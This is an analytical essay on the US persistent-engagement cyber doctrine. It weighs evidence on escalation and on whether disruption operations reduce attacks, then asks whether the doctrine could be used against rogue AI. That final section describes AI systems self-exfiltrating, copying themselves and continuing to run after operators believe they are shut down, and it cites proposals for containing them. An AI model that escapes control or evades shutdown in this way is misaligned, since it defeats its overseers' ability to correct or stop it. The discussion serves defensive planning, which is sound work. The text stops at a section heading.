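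The danger of constant contact depends on what the rivals are competing for. In a balanced competition, neither side seeks overall supremacy. Each takes what it can within limits, and may avoid escalation simply because it would do too much harm to its own interests. In a competition for dominance, each side still acts with restraint but hopes eventually to impose its own rules. Because losing would be so damaging, the rivals are tempted to test who will accept more risk. Mutually agreed rules would help them more than they would help balanced competitors, but would also be harder to negotiate.

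Healey and Snyder's historical cases of limited competition ended very differently. Britain forced France to back down at Fashoda in 1898 without a war. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a limited conventional conflict at Kargil. The great powers survived a series of crises after 1905 but went to world war in 1914, though many observers in the decades before the war had seen colonial rivalry as a safety valve.

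These cases show that a rivalry can stay limited for years and then escalate. They are a poor guide to how likely that is in cyberspace, since they all involved troops or fleets contesting territory. Healey and Snyder also argue that cyber conflict has stayed limited because relations between the great powers were generally peaceful. The war in Ukraine is some evidence against this. US-Russian relations collapsed in 2022, and Nakasone publicly acknowledged offensive American cyber operations in support of Ukraine, yet Russia did not respond with force against the United States. Nuclear weapons may explain that restraint better than anything the two sides had learned in cyberspace.

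### How the persistence theorists answer

In an October 2026 rejoinder, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett welcome critique as a way to make their theory more precise, and they note that the theory has spread into many countries' cyber strategies and the work of civilian agencies. That spread is evidence that officials find the theory useful, but it could also result from an unstable rivalry, since governments under attack look for new strategies.

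Their earlier book addresses stability more directly, calling cyberspace "macro-resilient (and thus stable)", as quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Binary error*. If this means that the network as a whole keeps working while intruders break into parts of it, Healey and Snyder could accept the claim without changing their argument. The internet has survived every attack so far, but that doesn't show whether the governments attacking one another through it will stay within limits.

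A more important answer comes from Fischerkeller (2022), who in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* limits the theory's account of bounded competition to day-to-day rivalry. A militarized crisis is different because important national interests are at stake, war is more likely and leaders feel they have little time. He knows of no case in which two nuclear-armed peers used cyber operations against each other during such a crisis, and he finds no research that justifies confidence that the operations would calm one.

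Fischerkeller describes two ways cyber operations could make a crisis worse. Escalation is inadvertent when a government does something it considers mild but the other side considers serious. Escalation is accidental when an operation has effects that nobody ordered, perhaps because a military network also carries civilian traffic or because damage to a local power system spreads to the wider grid. Fischerkeller is also skeptical of reversible operations, which military doctrine treats as less risky, because a victim in the middle of a crisis may not wait to find out whether its systems will come back.

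Fischerkeller, one of the theory's founders, is more pessimistic about crises than many of the doctrine's critics. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary competition makes crises more likely. Fischerkeller says that such competition had not yet pushed states into a crisis through misunderstanding. But he defines a militarized crisis as one in which coercion has already passed the limit on force, so the theory doesn't cover the steps leading up to one. A government that sends teams into a rival's networks every day would most need to understand those steps.

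### The 2019 operation against Iran

In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers near the Persian Gulf and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off retaliatory airstrikes at the last minute, concerned that they might kill about 150 people and escalate the conflict. But he let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead, and Iran did not respond violently. The Washington Post reported that the target was a database used to plan attacks on tankers.

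In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) cite this as a clear example of pressure release, their term for the effect Rovner described, in which a cyber operation lets a leader act without using force. Iran's leaders seem to have reasoned similarly. In September 2020, officials told The New York Times that the supreme leader was blocking any large, direct retaliation against the United States and allowing only cyber activity.

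Other research helps explain why cyber operations rarely cause escalation. As Healey and Jervis summarize it, Erica Lonergan (then Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber capabilities are "imperfect tools of escalation". They may not be ready when a crisis comes, and their effects are often limited and hard to predict. Using one can expose the vulnerability it depends on and let the victim fix it. A victim who wants to respond with force has few options that seem proportionate. Persistent engagement may weaken the first restraint, because teams that work in an adversary's networks every day are more likely to have a capability ready.

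The Iranian case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Trump had already canceled the airstrikes when the cyber operation went ahead, and without the operation he might have imposed sanctions or done nothing. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war. The operation was a single response to a particular event, so Iran's reaction is limited evidence of how a state behaves under constant pressure.

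### How a crisis could reverse the effect

Healey and Jervis think the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation, which is why they write of "situational" stability. Pressure release is the normal pattern in calm times or when everyone wants to limit a conflict. They describe three ways in which it could fail:

- Cyber conflict could itself start a crisis, through recklessness or a mistake. They call this a spark.
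- A crisis over something else, such as territory, could lead states to use far more destructive cyber operations than they would in peacetime ("pull out the big guns").
- Fear of the other side's cyber forces could tempt a state to strike early. This is the "escalation inversion", because a tool that calmed smaller disputes now makes a large one worse.

The inversion happens because access to an enemy network can disappear with one software update, so a commander who expects war may feel that he must use it before he loses it. Healey and Jervis compare this to American bomber bases near the Soviet Union in the 1950s, which threatened the Soviets and were easy for them to destroy. That combination invites a surprise attack. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, told them that the incentives to open a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

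Defend forward could add to this danger because an intruder's purpose is hard to judge. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), an Atlantic Council paper by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, says the United States revealed in the same month as the Iranian operation that it had placed malware in Russia's power grid. The paper describes the malware as a deterrent to interference in American affairs. A Russian engineer who found it during a confrontation, such as one over the Baltic states, could reasonably take it for the start of an attack.

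Healey and Singh sort the same forces into amplifiers and dampeners. The dampeners include fear of retaliation, tacit bargaining and the long preparation that the most damaging operations need. The amplifiers include dozens of new cyber commands, which have to justify their budgets, and software flaws shared by millions of machines, which let an attack spread well beyond its target. Rivals also have few direct channels for explaining an accident. Some conditions can work either way. Uncertainty about how a rival will respond, for example, may make a leader cautious in calm periods but panicky in a crisis. The war in Ukraine shows that dampeners can fail when a state stops trying to limit the harm it does.

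Healey co-wrote this article, the 2020 paper and the 2026 critique, so their agreement should not count as three independent findings. None of them estimates how strong any amplifier or dampener is. Until someone does, people can use the lists to explain calm and escalation equally well after the fact.

### Surveys of the public

Jensen and Valeriano's brief reports a YouGov survey of about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel, conducted in December 2018 and January 2019. Respondents advised a fictional country, Green, in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green had cyber options for its response. After removing incomplete answers, they had 2,993 responses.

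| Recommended response | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39.0% | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Respond proportionally | 51.2% | 33.2% | 47.4% |
| Escalate | 9.9% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in every country, and within each country its share varied by less than three percentage points across the four versions of the scenario. This counts against the idea that a cyber attack is especially likely to enrage people. Jensen and Valeriano go further and say that cyber operations offer states a way out of crises, but their evidence for this is weaker. Among Russians, 53% of those with cyber options chose to de-escalate, against 49% of those without, and with about 500 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance. Americans chose a show of military force less often when they had cyber options (66 times, against 110 without), but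 part of that drop may be because they had more choices.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran another experiment on the American public, which Fischerkeller describes, as do Healey and Jervis. Respondents considered an attack on an American power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. They took the cyber attack less seriously than a physical attack with the same effect, and were more reluctant to answer it with force. Kreps and Schneider saw this reluctance as a firebreak between cyber conflict and war. Healey and Jervis worry that an adversary who knew about the reluctance would be tempted to try a destructive attack, expecting to get away with it.

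Each respondent in these surveys reacted once to a new situation. Their answers can show how people judge a single cyber attack, but not how two sides would react to each other over time. Someone who would tolerate one intrusion might feel differently about the fortieth. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, who don't command cyber forces, though their anger can limit what leaders are able to ignore.

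### War games

Schneider analyzed crisis games that 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders played at the Naval War College from 2011 to 2016. In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after they had used conventional weapons. Some players feared that a cyber attack could lead to nuclear war.

Scholars draw opposite lessons from this. Jensen and Valeriano cite it to show that officials are reluctant to escalate. Fischerkeller cites it to show that officials regard cyber operations as escalatory in a crisis, which would make them a poor way to defuse one. Both readings fit the evidence. Players held back because they thought the operations were dangerous, and a targeted country might think so too.

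Later games had different results. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites that included Harvard, the Naval War College, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equal rival, first in a tense standoff and then during an invasion. Some teams had an exploit that could cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, some learned that the enemy had one against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

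No team used nuclear weapons in the standoff. During the invasion, 9% did, and all of them had the exploit. The rate was 21% among teams that had the exploit and weren't vulnerable themselves, and 11% among teams that had the exploit but were also vulnerable. Teams that were vulnerable and had no exploit tended to be more cautious, although some tried to protect their deterrent by letting lower commanders or machines decide when to launch. Confidence from having the exploit therefore led to nuclear use more than fear of being vulnerable did. Teams used the exploit eagerly, and 19 also attacked the enemy's nuclear forces by other means. About 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their invasion plans anyway.

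Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, so their percentages are not forecasts. More important for constant contact, the teams planned for each scenario without a live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. The game supports Healey and Jervis's concern about crises because it shows how a cyber advantage can encourage other kinds of attacks, but it cannot show whether years of smaller operations would lead to a crisis.

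Tantalus, a game from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, most closely resembles a continuing rivalry. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), three players build up their countries over 12 to 18 rounds while fending off attacks from one another. In each round they plan an action, exchange threats, revise their plans and carry them out. This lets the researchers see when a threat changes a player's mind, which is almost impossible to observe in real life.

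*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players. A relevant threat was as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as to stop a planned conventional attack. Yet players made such threats much less often when they faced possible cyber operations, as if they considered intrusions inevitable. These results are a problem for persistence theorists, who think threats do little against operations below the level of armed conflict. They could reply that the game delivers each threat clearly and in time, whereas a real government often does not know who is about to attack it.

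Booth and Reddie also think cyber operations may be less escalatory than people first feared, but their published work is about whether a threat stops a planned action. Researchers could use the same records to test whether one player's cyber operations made the others act more harshly in later rounds, which is much closer to the question of whether constant contact causes escalation.

### Records of real operations

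Data on real incidents avoid the artificiality of games. A study by Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness, which Healey and Jervis describe as perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind, found that rivals tend to respond only to lower-level incidents, usually in a tit-for-tat way that checks the intrusion without trying to dominate. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, a 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen, draws on data from 2000 to 2016 and concludes that attacks neither lead to more attacks nor deter them.

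If that is right, gain in this period was close to zero, with no sign of the spiral that critics fear and no sign that hitting back calms an adversary down. But the data end two years before Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, and public records contain only operations that somebody discovered and disclosed. If Iran retaliates for a secret American operation, a researcher sees what looks like an unprovoked Iranian attack. Gaps like this would make feedback look weaker than it is.

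Healey and Jervis look at the trend rather than single attacks, since a state may respond to a pattern of behavior. The American military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to over 900 by 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, and dozens of other countries set up their own commands. Attacks also became bolder. In 2008 foreign hackers broke into the Obama and McCain campaigns and quietly collected information. In 2016 Russia used what was by then an old technique, hacking email, but published what it stole.

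Attacks might have grown anyway as more of life moved online, but Healey and Jervis respond that officials repeatedly cited rivals' actions to explain their own buildups. An American general said in 2013 that Stuxnet had provoked a reaction from Iran, which would become "a force to be reckoned with". Such statements show how officials saw events, though officials also have an incentive to blame rivals because it helps them get larger budgets. Persistence theorists attribute the growth in attacks to American restraint. Both explanations predict that growth, so it can't show which is right.

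Escalation from cyberspace to physical force is easier to check, because airstrikes are hard to hide. The main publicly known case of a military response to hacking is Israel's airstrike on a building used by hackers from Hamas, which is not a state. Israel gave a warning, and the building was empty when it was bombed. Healey and Jervis, who usually side with the pessimists, found no case in which one state had responded to another's cyber attack with force.

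### Cyber operations alongside armed force

In 2019 the United States carried out a cyber operation on a night when it called off airstrikes. In its operations against Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026, it used cyber operations and airstrikes together.

These operations do not show that hacking leads to war, because the hacking was part of the escalation and cannot be isolated as a separate cause. Persistence theorists can also argue, without contradicting themselves, that armed attacks lie outside the competition their theory describes. Neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons, which limits the lessons for a crisis with Russia or China.

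Still, they may weaken the case for pressure release, which assumes that leaders use cyber operations in place of force. If the same operations can blind an enemy's defenses, they may also make force look easier and safer, much as the exploit did for Schneider's teams. Other governments will have noticed, so a state that finds Americans in its air defense network now has more reason than it had in 2018 to suspect an approaching attack and to react before it is sure. That would be positive feedback, although outsiders will find it hard to see before a crisis.

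### What would settle the dispute

Much of the best evidence is in classified files. Cyber Command knows when it acted against a particular group, and the NSA often knows what the group did next. Researchers with access to both could measure how severe each adversary's operations were in the months before and after American operations, and compare that with periods when the command was busy elsewhere. A return to the earlier level would support the persistence theorists, while a repeated pattern of more destructive operations afterward would support Healey and Snyder. The researchers would have to choose the time window in advance, because almost any two events can appear connected if the window is long enough.

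Researchers could also compare Japan, under its new law, with countries that still protect only their own networks. If contact provokes escalation, groups that attack both should become more aggressive toward Japan than toward the others. But governments tend to adopt such policies when attacks are already getting worse, so the comparison would need several countries that adopted them at different times.

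Games could fill some of the remaining gap. Researchers could adapt existing designs so that live opponents meet over many rounds, hide some of their operations and sometimes blame the wrong player. Half the groups would have orders to disrupt their rivals continuously, and the other half to defend and respond only to serious attacks. After ten or fifteen rounds, the researchers could introduce a territorial crisis and see which groups fought. That would test whether players had learned anything useful about one another's limits from earlier contact, which neither a one-time survey nor a game without an opponent can do.

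## Does disruption reduce attacks?

Evidence about escalation does not show whether persistent engagement reduces attacks, because one side can steal from the other every day without the rivalry escalating. The answer depends on what people count.

### Four things to count

Supporters and critics of the doctrine often have different measures in mind when they talk about success:

- **Operations carried out**, such as servers disabled or networks searched.
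- **Cost to the adversary**, meaning the time and money hackers lose.
- **Attacks prevented**, compared with what the hackers would otherwise have done.
- **Harm to victims**, including stolen secrets, ransoms and days without service.

Suppose Cyber Command disables 100 servers belonging to a ransomware gang. If the gang can rent new ones for $20 each, it loses $2,000 and perhaps an afternoon. Even if it loses a month, it may still attack as many companies that year by working faster afterward. And if it attacks half as many companies but chooses ones that pay twice as much, its victims lose the same amount in total.

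Real measures also diverge. In 2025 ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks than in 2024, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments, almost the same as its first estimate for 2024. None of these figures includes what victims spent on repairs.

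In OODA Loop's *Countering Adversaries and How to Count It*, Jason Healey finds the same split over a longer period. Companies took more than 400 days to detect and eject intruders in 2011 and now take about a dozen. Attackers also rely more on zero-days, unfixed flaws that are scarce and expensive. Healey reads these trends as signs that hacking has become harder. Yet since 2008 the number of incidents that companies report each quarter has risen more than sixfold, and the median loss per incident is about 15 times higher. He suggests that pressure drives out the weakest attackers, so those who remain are fewer but more dangerous.

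Some of Healey's indicators are ambiguous. The average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey thinks faster patching may have forced attackers to hurry, but they may also have become better at exploiting flaws. Companies' own defenses probably explain much of the improvement in detection, so crediting that improvement to Cyber Command would be a mistake.

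Official accounts of persistent engagement mostly report operations rather than results. Healey and Snyder complain that commanders' statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no victories. Rudd's account of homeland defense gives figures for deployments, host countries and partner companies, but none for how much harder to run or less harmful hostile campaigns have become.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

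Healey and Snyder argue that a successful strategy should by now have reduced the number or severity of attacks by states. Eight years after Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, they see no obvious reduction, and they think the consequences keep getting worse. They also say the strategy still has no stated criteria for failure.

The hardest case for the doctrine's supporters is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's entry into critical infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland to mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft judged, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The FBI later removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked American routers, an operation the Justice Department announced in January 2024. But DiMolfetta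 (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group then built another network. His sources say the victims include utilities and Energy Department facilities.

*Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) describes how Volt Typhoon's new network operates. The group hijacks small-office routers and other connected devices, links several into a chain, and uses the chain once to enter a single target. It often stays for only a few minutes or hours, erases its traces and discards the chain. Researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, have notified hundreds of victims over three years, including defense contractors, emergency communications providers, and energy, water and rail operators. Many are in Hawaii, California and Texas, which support American military operations in the Pacific. Mike Horka, who wrote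 the research, thinks the group is spying as well as preparing for a conflict, because it has copied documents about military operations.

Disabling one of these chains achieves little, since the group was going to discard it anyway. A supporter of persistent engagement could argue that American pressure forced Volt Typhoon into this laborious way of working. That would be a real burden on the group, but a disciplined spy service might work this way without any pressure.

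Harm to victims is also a poor measure of Volt Typhoon's success, because most of the harm would come in a war. Today the power would stay on whether the group had lost its access or was waiting to use it. A better measure would be how many important systems the group could disable at a given time, and how long it would need to regain lost access. Rudd told senators that the command is countering Chinese efforts to burrow into critical infrastructure, but he did not say how much access China has lost.

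Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, spied on Americans through their telephone companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. The harm occurs as soon as the hackers copy the calls and records, and ejecting them later doesn't undo it. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies had kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. This suggests that the government had trouble enforcing its own restrictions at home, which operations abroad can't fix. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That doesn't prove the company helped the hackers, since internet traffic passes through many networks.

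American authorities are still finding and disrupting Chinese hacking campaigns. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes one that used hijacked devices against key sectors and federal agencies for years before the authorities acted in August 2026. Cyber Command shares responsibility for failing to prevent these campaigns with the companies and civilian agencies that protect most American networks. But defending critical infrastructure is one of its assigned missions, so its supporters can't place all the responsibility on others.

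### The attacks that didn't happen

Supporters reply that critics should compare the number of attacks with the number there would have been without the doctrine. If attacks doubled from 100 to 200 but would otherwise have reached 300, the operations prevented a third of those 300. Nakasone and Michael Sulmeyer made a version of this argument in an article discussed in War on the Rocks. They warned that Chinese espionage and North Korean theft would "continue unabated" under a policy of inaction.

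Supporters of the doctrine can also argue that its best results are secret. Healey and Snyder accept that Cyber Command may have stopped particular campaigns without disclosing it, but they don't think such successes amount to stability.

Another reply is that Cyber Command promised only to limit the accumulated loss from attacks, not to end them. After the 2018 midterm elections, Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty, who led Army Cyber Command, said he knew of no single event that would stop Russia's hackers. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, quotes him as wanting to "impose as much cost as possible". War on the Rocks noted that official aims had narrowed since the 2018 vision, which also claimed that persistent engagement would help with coercion and setting norms.

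Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they fit any result. If attacks fall, defenders can credit the doctrine, and if attacks rise, they can say the rise would have been larger without it. Healey's *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence* (2019) tried to avoid this problem by setting out opposing predictions early. "Hawks" expected American operations to reduce destabilizing incidents, while "owls" feared the operations would cause more of them. Testing these predictions requires a baseline, because incidents were already increasing.

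Commanders could make the claim testable by writing down a forecast before each operation. They might predict that a gang will name no victims for a month and half its usual number for the next two months. An inspector general with the right clearances could later publish how often the forecasts came true, without naming any targets. The count would have to include operations that failed.

The command has too few people to disrupt every suitable target, which makes another test possible. Officials could choose at random among targets of similar importance, then compare how often the disrupted and untouched groups attacked over the following year. If the rates were the same, the operations probably prevented few attacks.

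Outside researchers have less data. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a public dataset of cyber incidents between states from 2000 to 2020. The dataset covers little more than two years of persistent engagement and, like other public records, misses undisclosed intrusions.

### Speed, intensity and control

Difficulty may have prevented some attacks. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that cyber operations are a form of subversion, which he defines as secretly exploiting a system to make it do things its designers or users did not intend. The attacker depends on flaws in someone else's system and has to avoid discovery until the effect occurs. As a result, under given conditions, improving the speed of an operation, the intensity of its effects or the attacker's control over them usually means giving up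 some of the other two.

A hacker who wants to shut down a regional power grid needs access to many specialized machines and time to learn how they work. If she hurries, she is more likely to get caught or to misjudge what her program will do. If she lets the program spread by itself to save time, it may reach systems she never meant to damage.

Malware that relies on a flaw may do nothing once the victim has fixed it. Bombs have this problem less because physics determines how powerful they are, and they remain dangerous when the target knows they are coming.

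Healey objected that secrecy should count as a fourth constraint. Maschmeyer replied that secrecy is a precondition for subversion, and that the effort of maintaining it causes the other three constraints to conflict. Healey also pointed to attacks that reach huge numbers of machines at once, and to the rise of artificial intelligence. Maschmeyer answered that a larger attack is harder to control and often serves no clear purpose. He thought new technology might change how much an attacker has to give up, but probably wouldn't remove the trade-off.

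The trilemma helps explain Volt Typhoon's patience. If the group wants a powerful effect at a moment of China's choosing, it has to prepare for years. Finding and closing its access is valuable because the group can't quickly replace it. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, can give up some control and move fast because they don't much care which company they hit.

Maschmeyer excludes espionage from the theory because a spy only needs to copy data. The theory therefore doesn't cover theft, which is much of what Cyber Command set out to stop with persistent engagement. It also weakens the argument about unseen attacks. If major sabotage is rare because it is difficult, the doctrine deserves less credit for the lack of such attacks.

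Cyber Command faces the same trade-off between speed, control and strength of effect when it secretly enters a gang's servers. Continuous operations require speed, and working on machines in allied countries requires control, so the effects will often be weak. This is consistent with the attack on TrickBot, which officials hoped would cause a short interruption. More teams would let the command prepare several operations at once, but each strong effect would still take time.

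An essay in Lawfare draws a more favorable lesson from the war in Ukraine, arguing that a steady tempo matters more than the quality of any one operation, partly because defenders adapt. This supports working continuously, but in a war even a brief disruption can help an army on the ground, whereas outside a war a weak effect has to be useful by itself.

Hunt forward operations largely avoid the trilemma. Because the host has invited the team in, it doesn't need to exploit a flaw to gain access, and it can ask the network's owners how the network works. The team has to stay hidden only from the intruder. Takedowns under court orders have a similar advantage when the hosting company cooperates.

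Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations suit "long-term, low-stakes competition" better than urgent crises. Such competition resembles the everyday rivalry that persistence theorists describe. But he expects such limited means to achieve only limited ends, which makes it harder to believe that cyber operations can change the balance of power.

### Before and after a takedown

Healey, JD Work and Neil Jenkins made an early attempt to study disruption systematically. According to CCDCOE's *12th International Conference on Cyber Conflict. 20/20 Vision* (2020), they collected data on more than thirty years of operations against hackers and proposed a framework for classifying them and measuring their impact. They applied the framework to selected cases, which are more useful for showing how a disruption works than for estimating how often disruptions succeed.

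Evidence about state hackers is thin. A student team examined how nine hacking groups, most of them linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, reacted to having their methods published. Columbia SIPA's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) reports that publication often hindered the groups in the short term but generally did not stop them or disrupt them for long. The team's full report, *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), warns that exposure may also make hackers more sophisticated. This is the closest available evidence on Cyber Command's publication of malware samples, and it suggests a modest benefit.

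Crime provides better data because criminals advertise their services and name their victims. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies "booters", websites that charge a few dollars to knock someone offline by flooding them with traffic. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. The paper compares weekly attacks before and after the seizures in four sets of records.

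| Source of records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout (a security company), main attack type that booters use | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million |

Vu and colleagues estimate that the seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks. The true effect may be smaller, because attacks often decline around Christmas. More than half the seized booters came back, typically within a day, although their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits. New booters apparently made up for the lost visits. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, every affected booter returned, typically within two days, and the researchers found no clear effect on the number of attacks.

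A 30% cut in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents roughly 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, or about 3.5% of a year's total. Keeping attacks 30% lower all year would take eight or nine equally effective takedowns. The second round failed, which is a reason to doubt that later ones would work as well as the first, though Vu and colleagues allow that more rounds might eventually drive out the most committed operators.

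*Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study of internet providers that hosted spamming computers, which found that most botnet takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. The 2021 paper also warns that criminals who survive a takedown may rebuild their networks to be more resilient.

A cheaper measure had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads that warned people searching for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks elsewhere kept rising. Growth resumed soon after the ads ended. The ads influenced customers, who were often teenagers and perhaps easier to frighten than professional criminals.

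Ransomware gangs seem to suffer more lasting damage, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), examined 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and seizures of the websites where gangs name their victims. Twelve came after the gang had already stopped or changed its name. After the other 17, gangs stopped in seven cases, continued in eight and changed names in two.

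It is unclear how many of the seven gangs would have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware brand survived only 70 days in 2022. Among the gangs that continued, the change in the number of victims was not statistically significant. LockBit, then one of the most active gangs, named 1,574 victims before a major police operation and only 19 after it, but the data end two weeks after the operation. Cl0p's victim count rose from 66 before an arrest to 464 after it.

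Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions instead of a single large one. That sounds much like persistent engagement, but they did not compare the two approaches directly.

In February 2024, police from several countries seized 34 servers belonging to the ransomware group LockBit and about 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, and arrested two of the criminals who carried out its attacks. In May they named its Russian administrator, and authorities sanctioned him. A year later, someone broke into a LockBit system and published its records from December 2024 to April 2025. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (2025), used these records to calculate that 11.5% of victims paid, compared with 54% before the police operation.

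This is strong evidence that LockBit was earning less, although victims of other gangs had also become less willing to pay. The two percentages come from different sources, and LockBit's administrator said the leaked system was an insignificant part of the business. The damage was not permanent. Arete's *LockBit 5.0* reports that the gang opened a new site in December 2025, about 22 months after the first seizures, and soon claimed more than 100 victims.

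This may be partly because the police damaged LockBit's reputation as well as its equipment. Criminals who rent ransomware need to trust the people who run it, and victims have to believe that paying will get their files back. A Chinese intelligence unit has no such customers, and RUSI argues that operations against criminals and state hackers should be judged by different measures. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, also separates the effect on one gang from the effect on ransomware as a whole. LockBit was still weak for most of 2025, yet ransomware gangs together claimed 50% more attacks that year than in 2024.

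### The fall in Chinese espionage around 2015

Healey and Snyder's best counterexample is the steep fall in Chinese commercial espionage around 2015, which they attribute to political pressure. The timing complicates that explanation. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement in September 2015, so the agreement can't have started it, though diplomatic pressure, under way by 2013, could have. In May 2014 the Justice Department also charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions before Xi's visit.

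Xi also had domestic reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit, since he was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption. China's civilian intelligence service took over more of the work, and its hackers were harder to detect, so some of the apparent fall may reflect better concealment.

All three explanations may be partly right, but they predict different patterns. If American pressure was the main cause, theft from American companies should have fallen more than theft from companies whose governments had said little. If it was the reorganization, military hacking should have fallen against all kinds of targets. If it was concealment, investigators should later have found many intrusions that began during the apparent lull.

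By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, but the lull had lasted two or three years, far longer than the six weeks that police gained against booters. This is only one case, and China had wider interests at stake in its relations with Washington than a criminal gang does. Still, the case makes it hard to argue that only continuous operations can reduce state hacking.

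### The 2025 pause

The one-day pause in offensive operations against Russia that Hegseth reportedly ordered in 2025 was too short to serve as a natural experiment. Vu and colleagues counted booter attacks by the week because daily figures were too noisy, even with tens of thousands of attacks a week. Serious intrusions by states are much rarer, and victims may not discover them for months. Russian hackers would still have been dealing with the effects of earlier American operations during the pause. Researchers also don't know which operations stopped, if any did.

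Even after a much longer pause, officials would have to wait perhaps another year for results, until victims had found the intrusions. They would also have to date each intrusion by when the hackers got in.

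## Do the doctrine's assumptions hold for rogue AI networks?

No published work appears to propose persistent engagement as a standing posture against rogue AI. People who write about rogue AI mostly discuss how to detect it or handle a single emergency, while Cyber Command's own plans treat AI as a tool. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is testing various levels of human oversight and has ruled out fully autonomous deployment. Any judgment about whether the doctrine would work against an AI that copies itself must therefore rest on analysis, starting with the doctrine's assumptions about states.

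Two proposals share parts of the doctrine. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls for disciplined monitoring, tighter operational security, and dedicated teams with resources in place before an AI escapes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out escalating levels of response. The lowest level looks much like Cyber Command's daily work: closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, and deploying AI against the rogue AI. But unlike persistent engagement, which has no final step, this plan is designed for an incident that ends. Responders cut off the machines and networks the AI needs, eliminate it, and only then restore service.

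### The case for borrowing the doctrine

The best argument for the model is that it doesn't depend on persuading the opponent. The doctrine was designed for rivals who ignore threats, and a rogue AI might ignore them too. If a hospital patches a flaw in its servers, a copy of the AI can't enter through that flaw, whatever its motives.

The doctrine also expects some opponents to survive each operation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-copying population is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. A company may believe it has switched off its AI agents while some keep running with nobody in charge. A standing force would still be searching for them a year later, by which time a task force set up for a single clean-up would probably have disbanded.

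Cyber Command would need less time to get started because it already has search teams, partner countries that invite them in, and a system for sharing warnings with companies. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few machines that defenders can identify. Officials who have to negotiate access first would probably miss this window.

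A skeptic could accept all this and still support only searching networks by invitation and sharing warnings. The case for going further depends on how many copies of the AI would run in places where nobody will cooperate.

### Contact with copies that hide

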